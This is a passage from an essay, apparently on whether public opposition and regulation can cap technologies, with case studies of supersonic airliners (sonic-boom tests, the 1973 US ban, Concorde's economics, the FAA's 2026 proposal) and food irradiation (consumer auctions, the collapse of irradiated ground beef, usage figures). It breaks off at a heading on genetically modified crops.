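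This restraint required little sacrifice. Nobody had a product to withdraw, and researchers can pursue most of the medical benefits without making a living organism. Maas lists conditions that have made restraint easier in the past, including a long path to an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. Mirror bacteria meet both, and Maas thinks AI meets them less well or not at all. The call has no legal force, and nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now, so its success so far is weak evidence that scientists can hold back from making something they want and are able to make.

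### How restraint takes hold

All three cases began among small groups of specialists. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, and they write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Government funders follow those reports. The molecular biologists who paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s could also settle matters within a small field. But in a small field one eminent person can undo a norm, as Crutzen did. Norms are also weaker among people who work in secret. Heninger concedes that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and kept developing them.

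The covid pandemic gives some support to Heninger's argument that innovation seldom moves to more permissive countries. Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the concentration of the best medical research in the West. He thinks most of the historical evidence is for worldwide pauses of about 50 years, and that there is much less evidence for longer ones.

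Memorable scandals and accidents can harden opposition to a technology. Critics of challenge trials often cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated until 1972. It was not a challenge trial, since the men already had the disease. Korzekwa can't tell whether such events cause opposition or mainly give opponents something to cite. Opposition can also arise without an accident, as it did with geoengineering and mirror bacteria.

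Regulators have a further reason for caution, because people blame them for harm they allow but seldom for benefits they prevent. Suppose a treatment has a 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people. Approving it saves 980 lives on average. But an official who takes full blame for deaths and gets credit for only one in a hundred of the lives saved would expect 10 units of blame against 9.9 of credit, and would refuse. This incentive to refuse depends on the official having no share in the profits, whereas a company that judges the safety of its own product has an incentive to approve it.

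The asymmetry shrinks when people can see the harm done by delay. During the pandemic, the FDA authorised the first covid vaccines after only 11 months, far faster than usual. The public saw the death count every day, so officials could expect blame for delay as well. People harmed because a strep vaccine went untested or a climate experiment was abandoned are much harder to identify.

### Cost, immaturity and who would have gained

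The most common objection to these lists is that the technologies failed because they worked poorly or were too expensive, not because people opposed them. Maas's electric car is the most disputed example. Lead-acid batteries of the 1900s stored roughly a tenth as much energy per kilogram as modern lithium-ion cells. By 1912 an electric roadster cost $1,750 and a petrol car $650, according to the US Department of Energy. The electric car's feminine image also came partly from its engineering, since it made short trips and needed no hand crank.

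Maas's defenders reply that culture and engineering can't be fully separated. More buyers would have meant more money for battery research, so prejudice against a weak electric car may have helped keep it weak. That is possible, but the $1,100 price gap is enough to explain the outcome, and the electric car probably doesn't belong on the list. The reply is stronger for geoengineering, where opponents blocked some of the experiments that would have shown whether the technology was ready.

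A harder objection is that any single actor may have had much less to gain from these technologies than their total value. Korzekwa admits that the temptation in the AI Impacts cases may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. Heninger's estimates for geoengineering support this. A large country acting alone would gain about $10 billion a year, or between 0.1% and 1% of the worldwide benefit. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies, with profits of $10–25 billion a year, could perhaps afford to cool the planet, but Heninger thinks they would gain little on balance and might face a backlash in important markets.

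Korzekwa replies that governments exist partly to obtain benefits that no company can capture. They subsidise solar panels and pay for obesity research, so they had some reason to want geoengineering and faster vaccines too. That is fair, but officials have a weaker interest in public benefits than owners have in profits, and Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of geoengineering.

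The two main cases, challenge trials and geoengineering, do not refute the narrow thesis that friction cannot cap a technology that offers its adopters quick, overwhelming advantages. Ordinary trials were a workable substitute for challenge trials, and the gains from geoengineering would be slow and go mostly to others. Among the cases here, the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence against the thesis.

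Geoengineering may become a better test, because more people now expect to gain from it. Stardust, a start-up that raised $60 million in 2025, and its competitors are attracting investors who bet that governments will pay to block sunlight (Hiar, 2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*). A former Trump adviser has suggested that the technology could also keep fossil fuels in use for a while longer (Hiar, 2026, *Trump ally floats Republican pitch for sun-blocking technologies*). A researcher in Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate, but established powers may have their own reasons to act. States and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic edge from these technologies (Lazard, 2026, *Planetary Power*). If so, a single country might gain far more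 than Heninger's $10 billion a year.

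## Supersonic airliners: noise rules or poor economics

Concorde, a British-French airliner, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. Some people blame the American ban of 1973 on civil supersonic flight over land. Others think Concorde burned too much fuel to make money even without the ban. The evidence favours the second explanation for the 1970s but is less clear for later decades, because the ban may have discouraged companies from building anything better.

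### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes, so they pile up into shock waves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that the shocks from different parts of the aircraft merge into two on the way down, one at the nose and one at the tail. People on the ground hear this sonic boom as a loud crack or something like thunder. The boom trails the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so everyone near that part of the flight path hears it, not only those near where the aircraft passed the speed of sound.

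Engineers usually measure a boom by its overpressure, which is how far the shock raises air pressure above normal, in pounds per square foot (psf). Normal pressure at sea level is about 2,116 psf. Concorde's boom from cruising height was 1.94 psf, a rise of less than a thousandth. That seldom harms a building in good condition, but the pressure jumps within a few thousandths of a second, fast enough to startle people and rattle windows.

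### Eight booms a day over Oklahoma City

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the American government to helping industry build a supersonic airliner, so the FAA needed to know how many sonic booms the public would tolerate. According to Gizmodo, its 150 supersonic test flights over St Louis in 1961 and 1962 had drawn about 5,000 complaints. For a longer trial it chose Oklahoma City, where one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing. Slate (2014) reports that the agency did not ask the city's elected officials, though the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate.

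Air Force jets made 1,253 sonic booms over the Oklahoma City area between February and July 1964, usually eight a day and never at night. Paul Borsky's *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* reports three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 residents. After 11 weeks, over 90% thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. That share fell to 73% by the end, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%.

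Borsky attributed most of the rise in annoyance to stronger booms. The FAA had planned for booms of 1.5 psf and later 2.0, but weather and other practical problems weakened them. Close to the flight path, the typical boom rose from 1.13 psf in the first 11 weeks to 1.60 in the last few, still weaker than Concorde's would be. In a commentary on the report, an FAA official and an academic engineer were less sure of the cause. They noted that public reaction did not change when the Air Force deliberately weakened the booms for part of July, so people may have become more tired of them.

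The survey may have made Americans look more tolerant than they were, because Oklahoma City had no booms at night and many residents thought the airliner was important to the country. Direct ties to the aviation industry seem to have made little difference, since 53% of people with such ties were annoyed at the end, compared with 50% of people without them. Borsky excluded from his main results the roughly 29% of residents who thought it improper to complain even if the booms annoyed them, because they might have hidden their feelings.

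Residents filed 4,530 damage claims, and over 40% believed that booms had harmed their homes. Engineers who monitored test houses found little more than hairline cracks in the paint. The government eventually paid 229 people a total of $12,845 (Jalopnik, *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*). The belief still mattered politically because people who held it were more likely to be annoyed and to complain.

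The commentary also raised the question of how large a majority would have to accept the booms before the government could call them acceptable. A rough calculation shows why 73% was not reassuring. A boom covers a strip of ground about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, so for an airliner at 50,000 feet the strip would be about 50 miles wide. At the average American population density of 1970, a route from New York to Los Angeles would have passed over about 7 million people. If 27% of them couldn't live with the booms, that would be nearly 2 million people on one route. The number might be lower, since booms weaken towards the edges of the strip, but a national network would have had dozens of routes.

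### The vote of 1971 and the ban of 1973

In 1967 William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which campaigned through newspaper advertisements and a handbook. Environmental groups joined the campaign, and some scientists warned that the exhaust from a large fleet might thin the ozone layer. The government was to pay most of the cost of developing the aircraft, and economists as far apart as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed this subsidy. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted by 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46.

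Boeing had the contract, and some 25 airlines had reserved about 115 of its aircraft. When Congress withdrew the subsidy, Boeing could have continued at its own expense but didn't, which suggests that neither the company nor its bankers trusted those reservations. The prospect of regulation probably affected their judgement too. In 1970 the FAA had proposed banning supersonic flight over land, so anyone lending money in 1971 had to assume that the aircraft would fly at supersonic speed only over water.

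In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. It did so because researchers could not identify a level of sonic boom that the public would accept, and the technology of the day could not reliably control booms. The agency said that it did not object to speed itself and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. Several European countries adopted similar bans.

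### Concorde's few customers

When Concorde first flew in 1969, 16 airlines held options to buy 74 of them. Pan Am and TWA, the two leading American airlines on international routes, dropped theirs on 31 January 1973, two months before the FAA published its final ban. Pan Am said Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-bodied jets, and would need much higher fares. Almost all the other airlines followed. The manufacturers built 20 aircraft, including prototypes and test models, and 14 entered service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. Both airlines were state-owned, and the two governments never recovered the development cost of well over £1 billion.

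Concorde had 100 seats and used roughly 250 US gallons of fuel per seat to cross the Atlantic, about three times as much as a Boeing 747. Fuel was cheap when the airlines took their options, but the price American carriers paid rose from about 13 cents a gallon in 1973 to 87 cents in 1980, after two oil shocks. The extra fuel for each Concorde seat cost about $20 at the 1973 price and $150 at the 1980 price, and more per passenger when seats were empty.

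Concorde's limited range was also a handicap. It could fly nonstop from London or Paris to New York but not across the Pacific, where a fast aircraft would have saved the most time.

Opponents fought Concorde at airports too, because it was very loud at take-off. The US Secretary of Transportation approved trial flights to Washington and New York in February 1976. Flights to Washington began that May, but the Port Authority, which runs New York's airports, kept Concorde out of John F. Kennedy Airport until the Supreme Court declined to intervene on the Authority's behalf in October 1977. Flights to New York, by far the best market, started the next month, almost two years after Concorde entered service.

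The bans on overland sonic booms closed off other routes. Braniff, an American airline, flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas in 1979 and 1980, but had to fly them below the speed of sound and stopped after less than 18 months. Malaysia and India objected to a service from London to Singapore, which ended in 1980.

Concorde halved the flight time from London to New York (National Geographic, *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde*, 2026), and British Airways made an operating profit on it for much of the 1980s and 1990s. But the airline had paid little or nothing towards developing the aircraft, and it got its last two for a token price. An Air France Concorde crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Flights resumed in late 2001, when demand for air travel was poor and maintenance was getting more expensive, and British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in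 2003.

### Was it the cost or the ban?

The best evidence that cost held Concorde back is that airlines could legally fly it over the sea and almost none wanted to. A dispute did delay the New York flights, but it came three years after most airlines had dropped their options. Even after the courts allowed flights to New York, no foreign airline bought Concorde for the Atlantic, and two state airlines could serve the whole market with 14 aircraft between them.

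The Soviet Tupolev Tu-144 offers a second test. It first flew two months before Concorde, and Soviet citizens had no means of campaigning against it. Its one passenger route, from Moscow to Alma-Ata in what is now Kazakhstan, ran entirely over land. It carried passengers on only 55 flights, from November 1977 to June 1978, and the state airline stopped them soon after a newer version crashed on a test flight. The Tu-144 was unreliable and painfully noisy inside, and like Concorde it used a great deal of fuel. The evidence is limited because the failure of a bad aircraft doesn't show how a good one would have sold, and Soviet planners did not answer to paying customers. But it does show that permission to fly over land was not enough to keep a supersonic airliner in service.

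Still, the ban mattered to some of Concorde's customers. Five American airlines that flew mostly within the United States (American, United, Eastern, Continental and Braniff) held 24 of the 74 options, and they had little use for a supersonic aircraft that could not fly fast over land. New York to Los Angeles was well within Concorde's range, and America was the largest domestic air market in the world. They might have dropped their options anyway because of the cost, as Pan Am did, but nobody can be sure, since they had faced the threat of a ban from 1970.

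More sales might also have led to a better aircraft. Concorde's manufacturers had planned a version with quieter, more economical engines, longer range and no afterburners, which boost thrust by burning extra fuel in the exhaust. They abandoned it because the first version sold poorly. Manufacturers of ordinary jets sold thousands of aircraft and used the income to improve them over several generations. Concorde stopped at its first generation, so its high costs are partly a result of its low sales, a problem that also arises with nuclear power.

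This argument has limits, because flying at twice the speed of sound takes much more energy per mile than flying just below it, and engineering can narrow that gap but not remove it. Higher oil prices after 1973 made the gap more expensive. An improved Concorde would probably have found more customers than 14 aircraft could serve, particularly with overland routes, but it is very unlikely to have displaced the 747.

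### What the FAA now proposes

President Trump ordered the FAA on 6 June 2025 to repeal the ban, and the agency published its proposal on 30 June 2026. Under the proposal, civil aircraft could fly faster than sound over the United States if the boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Once an operator showed the FAA that it could meet the limit, it would no longer need permission for each flight.

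The proposal relies mainly on Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, at about 340 metres per second near the ground on a mild day and 295 in the cold air where airliners cruise. As a shock wave descends into warmer air, it bends upwards. If the aircraft is flying more slowly than the speed of sound at ground level, the shock turns back before it reaches the ground. The highest speed that works is therefore about 340/295, or Mach 1.15 (1.15 times the speed of sound in the air around the aircraft), though winds and temperature can raise or lower it. People below may hear a faint rumble, which NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, compared with background street noise.

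Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company, demonstrated the technique on 10 February 2025 with its small XB-1 test aircraft. The XB-1 had first broken the sound barrier two weeks earlier, and was the first independently developed jet to do so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

The rule would restore only about half the time savings that the ban took away. Ignoring wind, climb and descent, a flight from New York to Los Angeles takes about 4.4 hours in an ordinary jet at Mach 0.85. It would take 3.3 hours at Mach 1.15 and 2.2 hours at Mach 1.7, the speed that Boom plans for its airliner over the sea.

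NASA is working on a way to recover the rest. Its X-59 research aircraft has a long, thin shape that keeps the shocks from merging, so people on the ground should hear a thump instead of a crack. It first flew supersonically on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026), and by mid-June it had reached its planned test conditions of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Ryan, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, 2026). NASA next intends to fly it over American communities and ask residents what they think, much as Borsky did in 1964. The FAA's proposal would ban thumps above 0.11 psf, because the agency thinks it is too early to say whether the technique will work for airliners. The United Nations body for civil aviation does not expect to finish an international standard for quieter booms until 2031.

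Critics also doubt that overpressure is the right measure. Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, objected that a United Nations expert panel had dropped overpressure in 2014 as a poor guide to how much a boom disturbs people (*FAA拟解禁超音速客机*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 2026). Two booms with the same peak pressure can sound quite different if one builds up more slowly. The objection may matter little at a limit of 0.11 psf, but it would become serious if the FAA later raised the limit to let aircraft fly faster.

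Comments on the proposal closed on 17 August (Knobbe Martens, 2026). The FAA must also issue a second rule, on noise at take-off and landing, and aims to finish both by mid-2027 (Walsh, *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*, 2026). Until then the ban remains in force. Congress is also considering a bill to allow supersonic flight over land, which the House passed in March 2026 and a Senate committee approved in July (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, *Rep. Troy E. Nehls Applauds U.S. Senate Committee*, 2026).

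### No airliner yet

No supersonic airliner is close to carrying passengers. Boom Supersonic's planned aircraft, Overture, would seat 60 to 80 people, and the company's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 130 orders and pre-orders from airlines including American, United and Japan Airlines. Concorde's 74 options are a reason to be cautious about that number. Boom has aimed to have Overture in service by 2029, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that it would take longer (EconoTimes, 2026, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*).

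*Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Boom Supersonic first ran the core of its engine in November 2026. The company also plans to sell the same core in gas turbines that generate electricity for data centres. It says this business will pay for the airliner and show how reliable the engine is. That may happen, but Boom might also lose interest in the airliner if the turbines are profitable.

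Private investors put nearly $1 billion into Boom, much of it while the ban looked permanent, because the company expected to make money on ocean routes. So the ban did not stop all development. Its effect on Aerion, an American company that designed a supersonic business jet, is harder to judge. Aerion closed in 2021 after failing to raise enough money to build the jet, despite claiming orders worth over $11 billion. Investors might have been more willing if customers could have flown it at supersonic speed across America, though a new aircraft and engine would still have cost billions to develop.

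Supersonic airliners failed commercially, and regulation reinforced that failure. The ban prohibited supersonic airline flights over the United States, but in its first two decades it probably prevented few that airlines could have run at a profit. It is more likely to have delayed supersonic airliners since about 2000, as engines and materials improved and the number of rich travellers grew. Lifting the ban should help to settle the question, because if nobody can sell a supersonic airliner even then, cost was the main obstacle all along.

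## Food irradiation: approved by regulators, little used by shops

American regulators have approved irradiation for a growing list of foods since 1963, yet shops sell very little irradiated meat. The usual explanation is that the word "radiation" puts shoppers off. If so, public refusal can cap a technology that the law permits. But shops may have wrongly expected shoppers to refuse it, or cooking, steam and chemicals may kill germs well enough without it.

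### Rays and doses

Irradiation plants treat food in a shielded room with one of three kinds of radiation. Gamma rays from radioactive cobalt-60 or caesium-137 can pass through a whole pallet of food. Electron beams need only electricity, not radioactive material, but they penetrate just a few centimetres, so operators treat food in thin layers. X-rays, which a machine makes by firing electrons at a metal target, penetrate deeply, and the machine can be switched off, unlike a radioactive source. All three damage the DNA of microbes and insects so that they cannot reproduce, and none makes the food radioactive.

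Radiation dose is measured in grays, or joules of energy per kilogram, and food doses can reach thousands of grays, or kilograys (kGy). *Food safety and irradiation* (Tauxe, 2001) explains that organisms with more DNA die at lower doses. Less than 0.1 kGy kills insects and parasites and stops potatoes from sprouting. Between 1.5 and 4.5 kGy kills most bacteria that cause food poisoning, and 10 to 45 kGy inactivates bacterial spores and some viruses. About 0.3 kGy kills 90% of *E. coli* O157, the strain that caused the worst hamburger outbreaks, and each further 0.3 kGy kills 90% of the survivors, so 1.5 kGy leaves one bacterium in 100,000. The American limit for fresh meat, 4.5 kGy, warms it by little more than 1°C, so the meat stays raw.

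Irradiation does not suit every food. Fatty meat can develop an unpleasant smell, grapefruit goes mushy, and raw oysters may die, which shortens their shelf life.

### Safety reviews and American approvals

In 1980 experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and two other United Nations agencies concluded that food irradiated at an average dose of up to 10 kGy posed no toxicological hazard. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted a standard on that basis in 1983, and a WHO study group later found higher doses safe too. Scientists had fed irradiated food to several generations of laboratory animals without ill effects. The main nutritional effect was a modest loss of a few vitamins, particularly thiamine.

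The FDA reached the same view, but slowly, because a 1958 law classed irradiation as a food additive, so each new use needs its own petition. The agency approved irradiation of wheat flour in 1963 and potatoes in 1964, then pork, fruit, vegetables, herbs and spices in 1986. It approved poultry in 1990 and red meat in 1997, but producers also needed permission from the Department of Agriculture (USDA), which took two more years for poultry and three for red meat. The FDA approved spinach and iceberg lettuce in 2008, after contaminated spinach caused an outbreak of illness. Eustice and Bruhn (2013), in *Consumer Acceptance and Marketing of Irradiated Foods*, report that nobody used the lettuce approval, probably because bagged salads also contain carrots and cabbage, which the FDA had not approved at the necessary dose.

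Irradiated food sold in American shops must carry the Radura, a symbol like a flower in a broken circle, and the words "Treated with radiation" or "Treated by irradiation". A sausage that contains irradiated pepper usually needs no such label. The European Union (EU) requires labelling for irradiated ingredients too.

### The collapse of irradiated ground beef

In 1993 an *E. coli* outbreak from undercooked hamburgers killed four Americans and hospitalised hundreds. Irradiation seemed an obvious remedy, because grinding mixes meat from many animals and spreads surface bacteria throughout. The defence company Titan spent $10 million on an electron-beam plant in Sioux City, Iowa, for its subsidiary SureBeam, and the first beef went on sale in Minnesota in May 2000. By November 2002 the Giant and Hy-Vee chains were advertising irradiated ground beef, and Albertson's was preparing to launch it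 in about 250 Jewel supermarkets (Callahan, 2002, *Supermarkets Test Appetite for Irradiated Meat*). At one point SureBeam had exclusive contracts with firms that held 85% of the country's ground beef production capacity.

The irradiation company SureBeam filed for bankruptcy in January 2004, amid allegations of mismanagement and a federal investigation (Vosburgh, 2004, *SureBeam Leaving Retailers in the Cold*). This left supermarkets with no supplier. The irradiation researcher Dennis Olson thought accounting troubles contributed less to the company's failure than the overhead costs of building so many plants.

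Accounts differ on whether shoppers had refused the beef. A spokesman for Pick n Save, a Wisconsin chain, saw "absolutely no consumer acceptance", according to Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposed irradiation. The Tops chain said demand had been limited. The *Food Irradiation Update* from the IFT, a society of food scientists, describes the beef as a success in some supermarkets. Olson's explanation also points to weak demand, since overheads ruin a company only when its plants stand idle.

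Some of the business survived. Eustice, who ran the Minnesota Beef Council and promoted irradiation, estimated with Bruhn that Americans bought 15 to 18 million pounds of irradiated ground beef and poultry in 2011. Americans eat roughly 9 billion pounds of ground beef a year, so the irradiated share was at most about 0.2%. Omaha Steaks, which sells by mail, has irradiated all its ground beef since 2000 and has invested in its own X-ray plant. Its customers never see untreated ground beef beside the treated kind, which may be part of why the company has kept irradiating.

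### An auction for pork sandwiches

Fox, Hayes and Shogren (2002), in *Consumer Preferences for Food Irradiation*, tested how conflicting claims affect demand. They gave 87 food shoppers in Ames, Iowa, an ordinary pork sandwich each and let them bid to swap it for an irradiated one, free of the parasitic worm *Trichinella*. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so each shopper's best strategy was to bid what the swap was worth to them. The shoppers bid in ten rounds, and a random draw decided which one counted. Everybody had to eat a sandwich before leaving.

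In the first five rounds, the bidders had only a neutral description, and about 60% offered some money. Then 18 people read a favourable description from the American Council on Science and Health, 19 read an unfavourable one from the campaign group Food & Water, which linked irradiation to cancer, and 50 read both. The share offering money rose to almost 90% among those who read the favourable description and fell to 10–15% among those who read the unfavourable one. Among people who read both, it fell by about 20 percentage points, and only one of the 50 raised their bid. By the last round, 63% of this group bid nothing (Iowa State University, 2001, *Negative Information Outweighs Positive in Food Safety Controversies*).

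A bid of a few cents would be too low to lead to a purchase in a shop. In *Valuing Conflicting Public Information About a New Technology*, Rousu and Shogren (2006) therefore assumed that an irradiated sandwich would cost 30 cents more than an ordinary $2 one, and counted the people who bid at least 30 cents just before and just after reading the information.

| Description | People | Would buy before | Would buy after |
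|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 18 | 39% | 56% |
| Unfavourable | 19 | 26% | 5% |
| Both | 50 | 38% | 18% |

The favourable description did reduce the effect of the unfavourable one. Rousu and Shogren estimated that people who switched to the ordinary sandwich were better off by $1.80 each if they had read only the unfavourable description, and by 60 cents if they had read both. But the favourable description persuaded nobody who had also read the unfavourable one. Fox and his co-authors warned that, if this pattern is common, people have more reason to make inaccurate claims about new technologies.

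The groups were small, and the auction itself may have prompted some bids. In *Experimental Methods in Consumer Preference Studies*, Fox, Hayes and colleagues describe earlier auctions in which the average offer for an irradiated sandwich rose from 44 to 73 cents over ten rounds, and 11 of the 15 adults bid. A separate group started with the irradiated sandwich and could bid for the ordinary one. Again 11 of 15 adults bid, some more than $2. Adults seem to have been about as willing to pay to avoid irradiated pork as to get it.

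The effect of an attack can also be reversed. In another experiment, 96 people chose between irradiated and ordinary chicken breasts and paid for their choice. After reading a government brochure, 79% bought the irradiated chicken. After then reading the Food & Water description, only 43% said they would choose it again. That rose to 82% after a television report and a point-by-point rebuttal. The second and third choices were hypothetical, however, and participants received the rebuttal last, which seldom happens in public debate.

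### Did shoppers refuse, or did shops expect them to?

Irradiated food sold well in several shop trials. In 1987 two Californian supermarkets sold irradiated Hawaiian papayas beside papayas dipped in hot water to kill fruit flies, and the irradiated fruit outsold the other by more than ten to one. A grocer near Chicago reported a similar ratio for strawberries in 1992. However, shoppers could see the benefits of irradiating these fruits, whereas irradiated beef is safer but looks like any other beef. Growers can leave papayas on the tree longer if the fruit doesn't have to survive hot water, and irradiated strawberries keep longer.

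Surveys show moderate interest in irradiated food rather than mass refusal. Frenzen, Majchrowicz and colleagues reported that in a survey from about 2000, half of American adults said they would buy irradiated ground beef or chicken, and a quarter said they would pay extra. More recent surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Ablan, Horr and colleagues presented in *Food Irradiation Today* (2026), found that about 40% of respondents were likely to buy irradiated beef, chicken or leafy greens and just over 20% were unlikely to. At least half did not know where to buy such food.

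Even if 40% of shoppers might buy irradiated food, a shop could lose money by stocking it if a few customers stayed away in protest. Suppose a supermarket has 10,000 regular customers, and half of them buy a pound of irradiated beef each week. If the shop earns five cents more per pound than on ordinary beef, it gains $250 a week. If each customer's weekly shopping brings in $25 of gross profit, losing ten customers to a boycott cancels that gain. The shop therefore has reason to refuse to stock it even when most of its customers would accept it, much as a regulator has reason to be cautious when it is blamed for harm but gets little credit for benefits.

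Fox and his colleagues wrote in 1996 that the major food companies had decided to forgo irradiation, "often under threat of boycott". *Foodborne Disease Outbreaks Linked to Foods Eligible for Irradiation* (Zlotnick, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rarity of irradiation to large fixed costs and the belief that consumers won't buy irradiated food. Processors were waiting for demand from shops, yet in a 2004 survey of American shops and caterers, about four in ten of those that knew of irradiated beef but didn't sell it gave lack of supply as the main reason.

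Retailers probably overestimated how many customers would object unprompted. But the pork auction suggests that a determined campaign could have turned many of the others against irradiated food, so the retailers' caution made some sense.

### The illness that irradiation might have prevented

Tauxe, an epidemiologist at the CDC, made a rough estimate of what the United States was giving up. He assumed that producers would irradiate half of all poultry, ground beef, pork and processed meat, and that these foods caused half of foodborne infections with five major pathogens. Half of a half is a quarter, so irradiation would prevent a quarter of those infections: about 880,000 cases, 8,500 hospital stays and 352 deaths a year. (The deaths he lists for each pathogen actually add up to 404.)

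Neither half was a measurement. The calculation also assumes that irradiation removes the whole risk from treated meat, and that the dirtiest meat is as likely to be treated as the cleanest. But it leaves out other pathogens and fresh produce. Zlotnick and colleagues counted 155 American outbreaks between 2009 and 2020 from foods that producers could legally have irradiated, which killed ten people. Most foodborne illness, however, occurs outside recorded outbreaks.

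The CDC's newer estimate for ground beef is much smaller. Irradiating half of the currently untreated supply would prevent about 23,600 illnesses and eight deaths a year from *E. coli* O157 and *Salmonella*. This figure excludes poultry, the main source of *Campylobacter*. Treating that much beef would cost $45–135 million a year at a 1989 estimate of 1 to 3 cents a pound, and more at today's prices. It would save about $10 million in medical bills, and the deaths prevented would add roughly $100 million in benefits if each life is valued at $13 million, as American agencies commonly do. Counting lost work and lasting kidney damage would raise the total. On these numbers, irradiating ground beef is a reasonable precaution, but the benefits are not so much larger than the costs that only prejudice could explain refusing it.

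### Steam, pressure, gas and the frying pan

Cooking ground beef to 71°C kills the same bacteria as irradiation at almost no extra cost, though many people undercook it. Slaughterhouses treat carcasses with steam and acid washes, which clean the surface but miss *Salmonella* inside the lymph nodes that end up in ground beef. Processors can also put packaged food under several thousand times atmospheric pressure, which works well for juice and sliced ham but makes raw beef look partly cooked. Together, these imperfect substitutes leave irradiation with a smaller advantage than its supporters suggest.

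Spice makers can kill microbes with steam or by fumigating with ethylene oxide, a toxic gas that the EU forbids on food. In the United States, where the spices shoppers buy rarely carry an irradiation label, producers irradiate about a third of the supply.

### Europe, Asia and the tonnages

The EU authorises irradiation in all member states only for dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, though some countries allow other foods under national rules. An attempt to widen the list began in 2000, but food businesses and consumer organisations opposed it, and the European Parliament stopped it in 2002 (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2021, *EU evaluates food irradiation rules as usage declines*).

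Use has since fallen. EU plants treated 7,832 tonnes of food in 2018–19, 5,029 in 2020–21 and almost 4,200 in 2022–23, when Belgium accounted for 70% of the total (Whitworth, 2025, *Use of food irradiation in Europe drops again*). The 2022–23 figure averages about 2,100 tonnes a year, or five grams per inhabitant. In 2020–21, frozen frog legs made up 76% of the total (European Commission, 2023, *Food and food ingredients treated with ionising radiation for the years 2020-2021*).

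American facilities irradiate around 120,000 tonnes of food a year, including 80,000 of spices and 20,000 of pet treats, according to *World Market Development and Consumer Acceptance of Irradiation Technology* (2016). A 2023 paper, *Evaluating Factors Explaining U.S. Consumers' Behavioral Intentions toward Irradiated Ground Beef*, gives only 97 million pounds (44,000 tonnes), so the American figure is uncertain. For Asia, Tamikazu Kume and Setsuko Todoriki counted about 285,000 tonnes in 2010, most of it in China. The world total is now about half a million tonnes.

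Half a million tonnes is roughly 0.01% of world food production. China's government supports irradiation and campaigners there have had little influence, but the country still irradiates only a tiny share of its food. This is the best evidence that cost and substitutes, not only public refusal, keep use low everywhere.

### Where use is capped

Spices are the clearest case of a cap, because European and American law both permit irradiating them. If frog legs made up 76% of the food irradiated in the EU in 2020–21, EU plants can have irradiated at most about 600 tonnes of spices a year, less than a hundredth of the American figure. A European manufacturer who puts irradiated pepper in a sausage must tell the customer, and most would rather use steam. Steam treatment is cheap, which makes that choice easy, but American firms can use it too. So it seems that when firms expect customers to refuse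 a legal technology, its use can stay far below the level it reaches elsewhere, at least when a good substitute is available. For most other foods in Europe, the short list of approvals is itself a cap.

American ground beef is a less certain case. Use of irradiation has stayed below 1% for 26 years, although about half of shoppers say they would buy irradiated beef. Fear of boycotts, SureBeam's failure and the modest benefit all contributed, but the evidence isn't strong enough to show how much each one mattered.

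Irradiated fruit is a growing niche. A dose of 0.06 to 0.4 kGy stops insects from breeding, so fruit from countries with dangerous pests can enter the United States. By 2013 the USDA had signed agreements with nine countries, including India, Mexico and Vietnam, and American shops were selling 30 to 35 million pounds of produce labelled as irradiated each year. Some mangoes cannot withstand the alternative, hot-water treatment, so shoppers can buy them only irradiated.

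Slow adoption need not be permanent. A German inventor patented a commercial milk pasteuriser in 1893, and opponents complained that pasteurisation would disguise dirty milk and spoil its nutrients. It became the American norm only by the end of the 1940s, after health officials had insisted on it, whereas no government has insisted on irradiated meat. Supporters also cannot count on younger people being more accepting, because in the CDC surveys 25% of people aged 18 to 29 believed that irradiation makes food radioactive, compared with 4% of those over 65.

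## Genetically modified crops: refused in Europe, grown elsewhere

Irradiated food is rare almost everywhere, so it is hard to say how much of its failure was due to refusal. The effect of refusal is easier to judge for genetically modified crops, because one rich region refused them while others did not. Farmers planted a record 216 million hectares of them in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*, but only about 70,000 of those were in the EU. Europe has resisted using modified crops much less than growing them, since its pigs and chickens are fed largely on imported modified soy.

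### Transgenic and gene-edited plants

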